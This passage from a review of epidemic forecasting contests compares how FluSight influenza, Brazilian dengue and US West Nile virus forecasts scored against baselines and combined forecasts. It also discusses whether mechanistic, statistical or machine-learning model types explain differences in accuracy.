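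For the seasons in which FluSight teams forecast hospital admissions, CDC's published evaluations score the weekly admissions forecasts but not forecasts of the season's start or peak. They show how well teams can forecast the next month, but not whether anyone can tell in October how bad the winter will be.

The baseline forecast also changed. CDC had no past seasons of the new count to average, so its baseline model uses the latest weekly count as its forecast for the coming weeks. That forecast is harder to beat when admissions barely move than when they rise or fall for weeks, so the number of teams that beat it depends partly on the season.

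### The 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons

Influenza returned in 2021–22 after almost disappearing for a year, and it came in two waves. The second lasted from February to June 2022, far later than usual. Hospitals did not have to report influenza admissions until that February, so Mathis and colleagues evaluated only forecasts made from February 21 onwards. Their results for the season therefore cover only the second wave.

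In that period, five of the 21 qualifying team models beat the baseline, which was the latest published number with CDC's standard intervals around it. (The paper reports six of 23 because it also counts CDC's combined forecast, which beat the baseline, and the baseline itself.) The best team model was Carnegie Mellon's CMU-TimeSeries, with a relative WIS of 0.74. The worst was SigSci-CREG, from the company Signature Science, with a relative WIS of 1.97, about twice the baseline's error.

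The 2022–23 season came early and moved fast, with national admissions passing 1,000 a week before October, peaking at 26,600 in early December and falling to 3,000 by the end of January. This time 11 of the 16 qualifying team models beat the baseline (12 of 18 by the paper's count). Northeastern University's mechanistic model, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, had the best relative WIS, 0.61, although it had been slightly worse than the baseline the season before. Johns Hopkins University's JHU_IDD-CovidSP had the worst, 1.88.

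It would be easy to conclude that the teams had learned to forecast the new target, and some probably had. But ten team models qualified in both seasons, and the relative WIS of all ten improved:

| Model | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| PSI-DICE | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| UMass-trends_ensemble | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| SGroup-RandomForest | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 1.02 | 0.61 |
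| GT-FluFNP | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| SigSci-TSENS | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| CU-ensemble | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| UVAFluX-Ensemble | 1.27 | 1.11 |
| SigSci-CREG | 1.97 | 1.33 |

Every model improved, whatever its method, which suggests a common cause. Most likely, the baseline did badly because admissions rarely stayed level in the second season. Its average WIS quadrupled between the two seasons. Teams also had more data by the second season. Several of the weakest models of 2021–22 did not qualify in 2022–23, and their absence raised the share of successful models without any team forecasting better.

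A model's average score also hides large differences between states. In 2022–23, relative WIS for individual models in individual states ranged from 0.32 to 12.35, so the worst had more than 12 times the baseline's error. A state health department that chose a model by its overall score could have picked one that did much worse than the baseline in that state.

### The 2023–24 season

The third hospital season was the first with fairly ordinary timing and severity. Admissions began to rise in early November and peaked in the week ending December 30, 2023. CDC received forecasts from 36 models, and 28 qualified for the final comparison. The baseline beat only nine of those 28, but just one, UMass-flusion from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, beat CDC's combined forecast.

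Coverage also improved. In 2022–23, no qualifying model had 95% intervals that covered 90% of outcomes. In 2023–24, nine forecasts did, including CDC's combined forecast. Teams had another year of data by then, but the season was also moderate and had fewer surprises, and one season isn't enough to tell which explains the improvement.

### The severe 2024–25 season

The next winter, two subtypes of influenza A circulated together, and weekly hospital admissions passed 50,000, compared with fewer than 30,000 at the peak of either of the previous two seasons. Admissions peaked twice, several weeks apart. The higher peak came in the week of February 8, 2025, far later than the December peaks that teams had seen in the hospital data. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (Redman and Mullany, 2026) gives these figures and reports that CDC had enough forecasts from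 38 models to evaluate them.

Teams had little past data to prepare them for such a season. The Carnegie Mellon group excluded the first two seasons of hospital data because the pandemic had made them unusual (Shemetov and Weber, 2025, *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*). That left only two seasons to learn from, and both had peaked earlier and lower.

CDC's combined forecast nonetheless did well by the usual measures. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the baseline over three seasons. The table shows the combined forecast's relative WIS, calculated from the paper's results, and the coverage of its 95% intervals.

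| Season | Relative WIS, nation | Relative WIS, states | 95% coverage, nation | 95% coverage, states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022–23 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 81% | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 91% | 92% |
| 2024–25 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 92% | 91% |

Of the three seasons, 2024–25 was the combined forecast's best relative to the baseline, even though its errors, measured in admissions, were the largest. Its average WIS for states was 75, compared with 43 the year before and 62 in 2022–23. The baseline's WIS rose even faster, from 57 to 125 in a year, as admissions changed more from week to week. A low relative WIS in a severe season shows that the forecasts improved on the latest count by more than usual, but it doesn't mean that a hospital could plan its beds more precisely.

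The combined forecast's intervals were more reliable than in 2022–23, but its 95% intervals were slightly too narrow and its 50% intervals for the nation were too wide, covering 70% of outcomes. These figures leave out the first six weeks of forecasts each season because Frutos and colleagues were testing methods that needed six weeks of scores to start. This excluded much of the steep autumn rise in 2022–23 and all forecasts before January in 2024–25.

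Individual teams had more trouble with their intervals. Delphi reviewed its own and other teams' forecasts for the season and found that most models' 95% intervals were too narrow. By its calculation, the best model was PSI-PROF, from the company Predictive Science, with an average WIS about 9% lower than the CDC's combined forecast. Carnegie Mellon's model was about level with the combined forecast. Delphi warns against drawing many conclusions from differences in the averages, because scores varied so much from one forecast to the next.

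InfluPaint, a newer kind of model from the University of North Carolina, also reached the top group. It is a generative diffusion model, a type of AI best known for producing images. It treats the coming weeks as the missing part of a picture and fills them in. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, an early version ranked tenth of 17 on relative WIS in 2022–23, and the model placed among the best in 2024–25 after the team improved the method and its training data.

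### The 2025–26 season

FluSight continued through 2025–26 on a similar scale, with forecasts of admissions until at least late May. In CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), the combined forecast drew on 37 forecasts from 29 groups, including one from Google. It put national admissions for the week ending February 28 between 4,100 and 24,000. The upper end is nearly six times the lower end, for a date 17 days away. The forecast was still informative for hospitals because it indicated that admissions would probably fall.

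The same CDC page reports that accuracy again declined when admissions changed rapidly. CDC's experts also publish a separate outlook for respiratory diseases each August. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the season's overall peak fell within the range they expected, but the individual diseases did not behave as they expected.

### Accuracy at longer horizons

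In every ILI season with scores, the best skill was highest one week ahead. In the three comparable seasons, it was much lower four weeks ahead. In 2017–18, for example, it fell from 0.54 to 0.26, so the best four-week forecasts gave the right range about half as much probability as the best one-week forecasts.

Forecasts for later weeks are inevitably less accurate, because small errors in the growth rate compound. If a team expects admissions to grow by 20% a week and they grow by 30%, its forecast is about 8% too low after one week and 27% too low after four. A team can stay well calibrated by widening its intervals for later weeks.

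The hospital forecasts show that teams did not widen their intervals enough. Mathis and colleagues give the coverage of the combined forecast's 95% intervals at each horizon:

| Season | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–22 | 89% | 86% | 85% | 83% |
| 2022–23 | 86% | 82% | 79% | 78% |

Each of these figures would be about 95% if teams had correctly judged how much uncertainty grows as they forecast further ahead. Coverage was also lower at four weeks than at one week for most models, 18 of 23 in 2021–22 and 14 of 18 in 2022–23, counting the combined forecast and the baseline.

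### Failures at rapid rises and peaks

The forecasts were less dependable in the weeks that mattered most than their average coverage suggests. In the combined forecast's worst week of the 2022–23 season, in late November, its one-week-ahead 95% intervals covered only 29% of outcomes, or about 15 of the 52 states and territories evaluated. The week being forecast had already begun when teams submitted their forecasts. At four weeks ahead, coverage in the worst week was 15%, or about eight of the 52.

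The intervals worked well in many other weeks of that season, with four-week-ahead coverage of at least 90% in 61% of weeks. The season's average was 78%, so coverage in the remaining weeks must have averaged less than 60%. In 2021–22, when the epidemic moved more slowly, good weeks were less common, but coverage in the worst week was much higher, at 75% one week ahead and 62% four weeks ahead. A health department that checked the combined forecast's record during a quiet stretch of 2022–23 would have trusted it too much.

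Other seasons had similar failures. Lutz and colleagues report that short-term skill fell around the peak in the ILI seasons. In 2023–24, a moderate season with no unusual timing, CDC found that coverage was lowest in the peak week of December 30. The combined forecast's national 50% intervals also missed both the rise in November and the fall in January.

Delphi reported that in 2024–25, models had about twice as much error around the peak as before or after it. But Delphi counted every week in which a state's admissions were at least half their maximum as part of the peak, and WIS rises with the size of the counts, so errors in those weeks would be larger even if forecasts were just as good in percentage terms. Coverage does not have this problem, so the coverage results from 2022–23 and 2023–24 are stronger evidence that forecasts get worse at turning points.

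Turning points are hard to forecast because the recent data fit very different futures. Suppose a state has 1,000 admissions this week and admissions have been growing by 40% a week. If that growth continues for three more weeks, the weekly count will reach about 2,700. If admissions instead peak this week and then fall by 20% a week, the count after three weeks will be about 500. The data up to this week may look the same in both cases, so forecasters have to rely on other information, such as how past seasons went or an estimate of how many people remain susceptible.

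Early in the 2024–25 season, Carnegie Mellon's model predicted a modest rise and then a decline. Redman and Mullany think it did so because it had learned from seasons with earlier and lower peaks. In its review, Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon group, also found that its forecasts went wrong mainly by predicting the downturn far too early, and that other teams' best models did the same.

Redman and Mullany's own model, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, used no data from past seasons. Its method, Hankel dynamic mode decomposition, breaks the counts from recent weeks into components and multiplies each by a fixed factor every week. A component with a factor of 1.3 more than doubles in three weeks and keeps growing throughout the forecast. This worked very well while admissions were rising steadily, and the model beat both Carnegie Mellon's model and the baseline for the first five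 weeks. But in January and February it kept projecting growth and greatly overestimated the peaks.

Those few weeks determined its score for the season. Its average WIS for states was 17% worse than the baseline's, while Carnegie Mellon's was 33% better. Redman and Mullany then tried capping each forecast at the highest count from the previous two seasons. They knew the cap was too low for such a severe season, but with it their model would have finished 12% ahead of the baseline, because limiting the worst misses removed more error than the cap added.

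A combined forecast avoids the extremes of both mistakes but tends to react too slowly. When some teams expect a rise to continue and others expect it to stop, the middle of their forecasts falls between the two. Mathis and colleagues note that most combined forecasts therefore predict too few admissions when the count is rising steeply and too many when it is falling steeply. Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths had the same bias. Some individual models do better than the combined forecast in these periods, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify them beforehand.

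An entry from Lehigh University labeled "humanjudgment" was the only one whose 95% intervals covered more than 80% of outcomes between October and January, during the rise and peak of the 2022–23 season. The team submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the full comparison, and high coverage can come from very wide intervals, so this is only a hint that people may be better than models at allowing for a surprise.

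CDC responded in 2022–23 by adding the simpler task on categories of change, at first as an experiment. The median of several forecasts can hide that half the teams expect a surge. But if those teams each put most of their probability on "large increase", the average of all the teams' probabilities will still show about an even chance of a large increase, which may be enough for a hospital to call in extra staff.

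## Later contests on dengue in Brazil and West Nile virus in the United States

The 2015 dengue challenge covered only two cities, but two later series of contests on mosquito-borne disease have covered whole countries. In one, which began in 2024, teams forecast dengue in Brazil. In the other, the CDC asked teams to forecast West Nile virus disease in every county of the contiguous United States in 2020 and 2022.

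### Brazil's first contest, in 2024

Brazil had a record dengue epidemic in 2024. The health ministry counted 6,565,716 probable cases and 5,954 deaths, according to Outbreak News Today's *Brazil MOH*. Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health research institute, notes that dengue also spread to southern and high-altitude areas with no earlier outbreaks.

That June, Infodengue launched a forecasting contest with Mosqlimate, a research project on climate and mosquito-borne disease. Infodengue is an early warning system that Fiocruz and the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university, run with the health ministry's support. The organisers invited experienced dengue modellers and gave them the same data on cases and climate. Six teams forecast weekly cases in five states over two years, so each model was tested ten times.

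One of the two years was 2024. By August 5, Brazil had already reported 6.4 million of that year's cases, according to Infodengue's *Dengue Forecast Ensemble*, so the teams knew while they worked that the year was exceptional. The contest was therefore retrospective, like the one in 2015, and a good score for 2024 doesn't show that a team would have predicted the epidemic in advance.

The organisers used several scores, according to *Forecasting Arbovirus Diseases* (2024) by Flávio Codeço Coelho, who leads Mosqlimate. These included the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. The weighted interval score (WIS) approximates the CRPS when a forecast consists of quantiles, and lower values are better for both.

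No model was consistently the best across states and years, least of all in 2024, according to *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control*, which evaluates the contest. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a Spanish research institute, reports in *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks* that its model, which used temperature, rainfall and drought, was among the best in that record year, particularly at capturing outbreaks that departed from the usual seasonal pattern. The institute was assessing its own work, but climate data could plausibly have helped more than usual because the weather was so unusual that year.

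Because the rankings were so unstable, the organisers treated the combined forecast as the main result, and Brazilian health authorities adopted it for planning. They built it by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the models' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1. A logarithmic pool gives an outcome very little probability if even one model gives it a probability near zero. The plain average in the 2015 contest did not have this weakness.

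In *Modelagem preditiva colaborativa para a previsão da dengue no Brasil*, Ganem, Araújo and colleagues (2026) report that the combined forecast had more precise intervals and a lower CRPS than the individual models. However, the organisers had tuned the combination to minimise the CRPS in recent seasons. If they compared the models on those same seasons, the combined forecast had an advantage that it might not keep in a new season.

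### The forecast for the 2025 season

In August 2024, Coelho presented two early versions of the combined forecast for October 2024 to October 2025. The organisers had trained one on 2023, a year of medium to high transmission, and the other on 2024. Both used stacking regression, which uses past results to set each model's weight. The table shows the median forecasts, in cases per 100,000 people, for seven of the 27 states (counting the Federal District).

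| State | Trained on 2023 | Trained on 2024 | Cases in 2024 up to the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| São Paulo | 1,646 | 5,421 | 4,726 |
| Minas Gerais | 1,519 | 6,478 | 8,552 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 553 | 3,315 | 1,941 |
| Paraná | 5,111 | 17,374 | 5,872 |
| Santa Catarina | 2,054 | 2,054 | 5,128 |
| Rio Grande do Sul | 982 | 982 | 1,804 |
| Federal District | 877 | 892 | 10,400 |

Both versions predicted that dengue would fall by more than 90% in the Federal District, but their forecasts for the largest states differed, by a factor of three in São Paulo and six in Rio de Janeiro. Multiplying all 27 medians by the states' 2022 census populations gives a rough national total of 2.5 million cases in one version and 7 million in the other. The higher total would have been a record. Nearly 2 million of its cases were in Paraná, where the forecast implied that about one in six residents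 would be reported as a case.

Experts at a public event on the forecasts gave a calmer message, according to Fiocruz's *Forecast of dengue cases in 2025*. They said the models did not predict another outbreak on the scale of 2024, although the south might have an even larger one than before. The first claim fits the version trained on 2023 much better than the one trained on 2024. Among the three southern states, only Paraná had a median forecast above its 2024 level, and only in the version trained on 2024.

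*A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases* presented a separate national forecast for 2024–25, with a 50% chance of fewer than about 1.5 million cases and a 90% chance of fewer than 3.8 million. These limits were much higher than the model's limits for the previous two seasons, mainly because its data now included the 2023–24 epidemic. In both projects, the forecast depended heavily on how much weight the modellers gave to one record year.

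The organisers' results for the next contest include scores for 2024–25, but those scores are for new models that teams entered in 2025, so they don't show which version of the 2024 forecast was more accurate.

### The 2025 contest and the forecast for 2026

The second contest was open to more teams and covered every state. The Global Health Network (2025), which hosted a webinar on the results, reports that 52 researchers in 15 teams from eight countries submitted 19 models. The organisers excluded three for methodological problems, and a fourth included no forecast. *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025* (Coelho, 2025) classifies the other 15 as five machine-learning, four Bayesian, three mechanistic and three autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past values.

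The teams' presentations, which Mosqlimate (2025) collected, show how different the methods were:

- The Barcelona model related cases to temperature, to drought over the previous three and twelve months, and to the state of El Niño seven months earlier. It let these factors interact, so that drought could matter more in a hot year.
- A team from the Getulio Vargas Foundation used Chronos, an AI model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of time series, and trained it further on dengue counts.
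- Imperial College London used a neural network that needed future weather as an input, so the team first trained another model to forecast the weather.
- The ISI Foundation in Italy simulated infection in people and mosquitoes, with temperature and rainfall setting how fast the mosquitoes laid eggs and developed.

Teams had to use each model to forecast three past seasons, from 2022–23 to 2024–25, before forecasting the coming one. Brazil's dengue season runs from week 41 of one year (October) to week 40 of the next, but teams could use data only up to week 25 (June), according to a second presentation with the same title by Coelho (2025). The forecasts were therefore for 16 to 67 weeks ahead, and teams could not update them once the season began. This was a much harder task than in FluSight or the 2015 contest, which allowed updates during the season.

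For the final ranking, the organisers added up each model's weekly WIS over the season and divided by the season's total cases. A model whose weekly scores add up to 40,000 in a season of 100,000 cases gets 0.4. Dividing by cases kept the record season and the largest states from dominating the ranking.

The organisers also changed how they combined the models. Each team submitted nine percentiles for each week, and the new combined forecast took the median of the teams' values at each percentile. Coelho reports that the results were similar to those of logarithmic pooling.

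In the fairest test, the organisers combined the five models with the best average scores in the first two seasons and compared the result with individual models on the third season, 2024–25. The combined forecast was 12% more accurate on average than the best model and more consistent across states. Because the organisers chose the five based on earlier seasons, hindsight about 2024–25 did not affect their choice, although it could have influenced how the teams built their models. The scores compare the combined forecast with other entries, so they don't show whether it would have beaten a simple average of past seasons.

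The Barcelona Supercomputing Center reports that its updated model again ranked near the top, with especially strong results in the northeast, midwest and southeast. Two high rankings are some evidence that the model is good, although both contests included the record 2023–24 season and results in the second also varied by region.

The combined forecast for October 2025 to October 2026 was 1.8 million probable dengue cases in Brazil, a little over a quarter of the 2024 total, with 65–70% of the predicted cases in the southeast. The organisers planned a third contest for 2026, with more participants and new ways of combining models.

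### The 2020 West Nile contest

West Nile virus circulates between birds and mosquitoes and sometimes infects people. Fewer than 1% of infections cause severe disease of the nervous system, such as meningitis or encephalitis, but doctors recognise and report those cases more reliably than mild ones. The CDC and the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists therefore asked teams to forecast the number of severe cases in each of 3,108 counties in 2020.

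*Evaluation of an open forecasting challenge to assess skill* (Holcomb, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of the contest, which fifteen teams entered. First forecasts were due on April 30, before the main July to October season, and teams could update them at the end of each month until July. They divided their probability among 15 bins of case counts, from zero to more than 200. The organisers graded the forecasts by logarithmic score, with a minimum of −10.

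In an average year, 88% of counties report no severe cases. In 2020, 181 counties reported a total of 559 cases. A forecaster who was certain of zero cases everywhere would have been right in 94% of counties and earned an average score of −0.58, better than the null model's −2.71, but that forecast would not help anyone decide where to spray for mosquitoes. Scores in this contest mostly reflect how well a team judged which counties might have any cases.

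The organisers compared entries mainly with a simple model that used only each county's past counts. It fitted a negative binomial distribution, a standard distribution for counts that allows for an occasional very large one. Only one team, from the University of California, Davis, finished ahead of this model, and its lead of 0.007 points was well within chance. Another top entry, from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, was also a distribution of past counts, with weights applied.

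The combined forecast, a plain average of the probabilities from the teams and the simple model, finished in the top third. It was better than any team at separating counties that would have cases from those that wouldn't, but the simple model scored better at every deadline. Holcomb and colleagues describe the simple model as substantially better, although they found no statistically significant difference between the two final scores.

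Updates raised the combined forecast's score from −0.357 in April to −0.253 in July, which means the typical probability it gave the right bin rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Much of this gain came from one team's large improvement between June and July. Teams mostly updated their data rather than their methods, and recent weather data seemed to explain part of the improvement.

Past counts probably did so well because they already reflect local conditions. A county with the right mosquitoes, birds and climate has had cases before, so adding those factors to a model separately may improve its forecasts little. But because the simple model relies on past counts, it gives a county nearly the same forecast every year and can't predict an unusually bad one. Maricopa County, Arizona, had 956 severe cases in 2021, nearly five times its previous record and more than 20 times its usual number.

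### The 2022 West Nile contest

Eight teams entered in 2022, this time submitting 23 quantiles per county. The organisers calculated the WIS on the logarithm of the counts (Harp, Holcomb and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of the 2022 West Nile virus forecasting challenge, USA*). They compared the April forecasts because those were the only ones every team submitted. At each quantile, the combined forecast was now the median of the entries and the simple model. The organisers also compared the forecasts with a cruder one, a single distribution fitted to all counties together.

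| Forecast | Average WIS |
| --- | --- |
| Combined forecast | 0.058 |
| Simple model (each county's past counts) | 0.059 |
| USC-INLA | 0.059 |
| hybrid-hybrid | 0.059 |
| LANL-NBandP | 0.059 |
| MSSM-WED | 0.061 |
| Datart-PoissonFE | 0.070 |
| AMbeRland-RandomForest_anomaly | 0.082 |
| One distribution for all counties | 0.088 |
| FINforWN-MCMaWN | 0.089 |
| Kansas–Bayesian | 0.126 |

Again, no team clearly beat the simple model. The combined forecast beat it by less than 2%, though the difference was statistically significant. Harp and colleagues see this as a possible sign that forecasters are improving. The change could also have come from combining the forecasts with a median, which limits the effect of a few poor entries, or from the different season and teams.

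Most of the error came from forecasting too few cases. The combined forecast's county medians added up to 425 cases, but the counties reported 826. This comparison makes the forecast look worse than it was, because the median is zero in any county that will probably have no cases, and some of those counties will still have a few. Even so, the teams underestimated a fairly quiet season, since 826 was well below the ten-year median of 1,386.

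Harp and colleagues also scored 49 counties that together account for about half of all past cases. The combined forecast also scored best there, but five team models and the simple model were not statistically distinguishable from it. Of the 1,054 counties that had never reported a severe case before 2022, 13 reported their first that year. Three teams scored slightly better than the combined forecast in this group, but these differences could also be due to chance.

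### Climate data in the West Nile contests

In the 2020 contest, forecasts that used climate data scored 0.187 points higher on average than those that didn't, after adjusting for other inputs and the date of the forecast. In the 2022 contest, models with climate data scored worse, both across all counties and in the 49 with the most cases. Population data was also associated with better scores in 2020 and worse scores in 2022. Models that used mosquito data scored worse across all counties in both years, but better in the 49 high-caseload counties in 2022.

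These comparisons are weak evidence about whether climate data improve forecasts. The 2022 analysis included only nine models, counting the simple one, and they differed in many ways, so one badly built model that used climate data could have made the data look harmful. "Climate data" also covered anything from a national average winter temperature to a county's rainfall in March. In a more controlled test after the 2020 contest, the organisers added a single climate variable to a basic time-series model, and every variable they tried made its forecasts worse.

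The organisers suspected that a single county has too few cases for a model to learn how climate affects them, and that the effect differs across the country. In *A Regionally Determined Climate‐Informed West Nile Virus Forecast Technique* (2026), Harp, Holcomb and colleagues therefore grouped counties into 11 ecological regions and chose the one or two climate variables most closely related to cases in each. Drought mattered most in the central United States. Over the 2005 to 2022 seasons, the model with one variable per region had 19% less error than a forecast based on past case counts, and the model with two had 22% less.

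These figures are probably too favourable. For each test year, Harp and colleagues refitted the model without that year's data, but they had chosen the climate variables using all 18 years. Six variables over ten months gave 60 candidates per region, and some would have matched 18 years of case counts fairly well by chance. Some regions' forecasts also used weather from as late as July, which no team could have known at the April deadline. Even with these advantages, a county-level version only matched the combined forecast from 2022, though it beat the simple model. As of January 2026, that contest was the latest West Nile challenge that anyone had analysed.

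### Comparison with the 2015 dengue challenge

Simple forecasts remained hard to beat. In the 2015 dengue contest, no team predicted the week of the peak better than the seasonal baseline in either city. The West Nile contests, which covered thousands of counties, had similar results.

The combined forecast again did better than most of the forecasts it combined, but its record against simple forecasts is mixed. The baseline outscored it on three of the six targets in 2015, and a forecast based on past counts outscored it in the 2020 West Nile contest. Its narrow win in 2022 is not enough to reverse that pattern.

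Unusual outbreaks were also the hardest to forecast. The Brazilian models were least consistent in the record year, and in both West Nile contests the combined forecast scored worse in counties where case numbers had varied most from year to year. Later forecasts were better in 2015 and in the 2020 West Nile contest, but in 2022 updates made little difference overall.

Most scores in 2015 were worse than the null model's, but this did not happen again in 2022. Six of the eight West Nile teams beat the baseline that used a single distribution for all counties, which is harder to beat than a null model. Better models may partly explain the improvement, but so may the switch from the logarithmic score to the WIS, which penalizes poor forecasts less severely.

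## The view that the type of model decides accuracy

Every team in a contest forecasts the same outcomes, so the difficulty of the task can't explain why some teams score far better than others. The most visible difference between teams is the type of model they use. Mechanistic, statistical and machine learning models could each plausibly suit epidemics best.

### How each type of model makes a forecast

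Mechanistic models use knowledge of how infections spread, which past counts don't contain. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, so a mechanistic model can forecast a peak while cases are still growing fast. Suppose a city has one million people, 700,000 of them still susceptible to influenza, and 20,000 people caught it this week. If everyone were susceptible, each infected person would infect two others the following week. Since only 70% are, each infects 1.4 people on average, and infections grow by 40%, to 28,000. As fewer people remain to be infected, weekly growth slows to 34%, then 27%, 17% and 6%. Infections peak five weeks from now at about 59,000. If they had kept growing by 40% a week, they would have reached about 108,000 by then.

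The weakness of this approach is that nobody can count the people who are susceptible. If only 350,000 people were susceptible, and each infected person could infect four others in a fully susceptible city, infections would still grow by 40% in the first week. But they would peak two weeks earlier, at about 41,000.

Team C in the 2015 dengue challenge handled this uncertainty with a simple susceptible-infected-recovered model and an ensemble adjustment Kalman filter. This method runs many copies of the model, each with different guesses about quantities such as the number of susceptible people. When new case counts arrive, the filter adjusts these guesses to fit the data better. The forecast probabilities come from the share of copies that predict each outcome, so if 30% of them peak in a certain week, that week gets a probability of about 0.3.

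Statistical models need no guess about susceptibility, and they often have few quantities to estimate. Suppose a team finds that next week's growth has usually been half of this week's. If admissions have just risen by 20%, from 500 to 600, its model forecasts a rise of 10%, to 660. The team then uses the model's past errors to calculate the uncertainty. If 95% of past outcomes fell between 25% below and 35% above the forecast, the 95% interval is 495 to 891. CMU-TimeSeries, the best team model of FluSight's 2021–22 season, is a more refined version that fits a separate equation for each quantile. But past errors only reflect conditions that have already occurred, so the intervals may be too narrow in an unusual season.

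Machine learning can find patterns that nobody specified in an equation, and it can learn from many places and seasons at once. One FluSight season, with 52 states and territories and about 30 weekly deadlines, provides about 1,560 examples of what happened next. Gradient boosting, a common method, learns from these examples with decision trees. A tree sorts the examples by questions such as whether admissions grew by more than 15% last week, and predicts the average outcome among examples with the same answers. A second tree predicts the errors of the first, a third predicts the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of trees.

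But all 1,560 examples come from one winter, so they contain much less information than 1,560 independent examples would. Trees are also bad at predicting values beyond those in their training data. A team can reduce this problem by having them predict growth rates instead of counts.

### What the dengue regression found

Johansson and colleagues tested the effect of model type by adding three features of each entry to their regression of dengue forecast scores: whether it had any mechanistic part, whether it combined more than one model, and whether it used climate data. Using climate data had a much smaller effect than the other two features.

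Entries that combined several models scored 1.02 points higher than single models (95% interval 0.91 to 1.13), which means they gave the correct bin about 2.8 times as much probability. Entries with a mechanistic part scored 0.65 points lower than the rest (interval 0.49 to 0.80), so they gave the correct bin about half as much.

These intervals are much too narrow, because the regression had no term for team and treated hundreds of scores from the same model as independent. Only five of the 16 teams used a model with a mechanistic part. If each team counts as one observation, the margin of error for comparing those five teams with the other 11 is about 1.2 points, which is larger than the mechanistic effect.

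The five mechanistic entries also had very different results. Two of them, Areté (Team G) and Team C, had the best average scores of any team across the six targets in the first half of the testing seasons (−2.69 and −2.72). The other three (I, L and A) came tenth, eleventh and twelfth, and the four teams below them all used purely statistical methods.

The table averages the published scores for weeks 0 to 24 in the same way.

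| Entries | Number of teams | Training seasons | Testing seasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a mechanistic part | 5 | −4.69 | −3.71 |
| Without a mechanistic part | 11 | −3.13 | −3.98 |
| More than one model | 8 | −3.48 | −3.32 |
| Single model | 8 | −3.76 | −4.48 |

In these weeks, mechanistic entries did worse only in the training seasons, whose results the teams already had. In the testing seasons they did slightly better, though by much less than the margin of error. The regression probably found that mechanistic entries did worse partly because it pooled both sets of seasons and included the later weeks.

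A model can fit seasons its builders have already seen and still forecast new ones poorly. Team M's statistical model had the best score of any team on San Juan's season total in the training seasons (−0.74) and the worst in the testing seasons (−7.66). Areté rose from the lowest overall average score in training to the highest in testing, and neither team changed its type of model in between.

The evidence that combining models helps is stronger. In the testing seasons, the advantage was 1.16 points, with a margin of error of about 0.9 when each team counts once. But this result depends on the organisers' decision to count Team C as a combination, although they mention only one susceptible-infected-recovered model in describing its method. If Team C counts as a single model, the gap falls to 0.88 points, which could be due to chance with so few teams.

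### Whether more biological detail helps

The successful mechanistic entries used fairly simple biology and fitted their models closely to the data. Team C modeled a single strain of dengue and left out mosquitoes. Areté included mosquitoes but repeatedly adjusted its model's settings to fit the case counts. Team A, by contrast, modeled two strains and several stages of mosquito life using values from published research, and Team I used 128 compartments for people alone.

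On each of the six targets, Teams A, I and L all gave zero probability to at least one outcome that happened, while Team C and Areté never did. The three teams' weak scores may therefore have more to do with how they expressed uncertainty than with their use of a transmission model.

A more controlled test on influenza also found little benefit from added biology. *Data Assimilation Substitutes for Biological Complexity in Hybrid Influenza Forecasting Models* (2026) compares how well versions of one partly mechanistic model forecast hospital admissions in North Carolina four weeks ahead, across eight past seasons. Training the model on earlier seasons improved accuracy by 22.4%, and adding data on emergency-department visits improved it by another 5.3%. Representing several influenza subtypes, or immunity that lasts from one season to the next, added little or nothing. The modellers entered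 a simplified version in FluSight's 2025–26 season and report that it ranked near the top.

Comparing these versions is more informative than comparing teams, because the versions differed only in the features under study. But the study covered just one state and influenza forecasts four weeks ahead. Immunity might matter more in a dengue forecast for a whole season, because the number of susceptible people could determine whether a large epidemic is possible.

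### Ten seasons of FluSight

Early influenza results favored statistical models. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* reports that they generally did better than mechanistic models that season, with significant differences for the peak week and for influenza-like illness two, three and four weeks ahead. The six entries that combined several of a team's own models did significantly better than single models on every target.

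The models in this comparison were loosely labeled. The paper reports five mechanistic models in its text but marks six in its table, including one that fitted a parabola to the season's incidence curve. The entry with the best average skill at forecasting ILI one to four weeks ahead was labeled "statistical", but it pooled crowd-sourced forecasts.

Models of the same type could also perform very differently. Two of the mechanistic entries used the same four compartmental models and three filtering methods, but differed in how they scaled the ILI data and estimated its latest values. One had an average short-term skill of 0.24 and the other 0.54.

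Reich and colleagues compared 22 models over seven seasons and found no substantial difference between mechanistic and statistical models, according to ContagionLive's *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models*.

The longest comparison, by Hines and colleagues, covers six ILI seasons and four hospital-admissions seasons. They sorted models into statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and hybrid types, then used a rank-sum test to check whether one type ranked higher by score than chance would explain. Statistical models led in the ILI seasons but not in the hospital seasons, and no type was consistently the best over the decade. They also found that teams with more years in the contest tended to be more accurate, so some of the differences between types could reflect the teams using them.

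Statistical models may have lost their lead because the target changed. They learn from past data, which the hospital count lacked at first. If so, they should regain some of their advantage as the hospital record grows. But the score changed at the same time as the target, so this explanation is hard to test.

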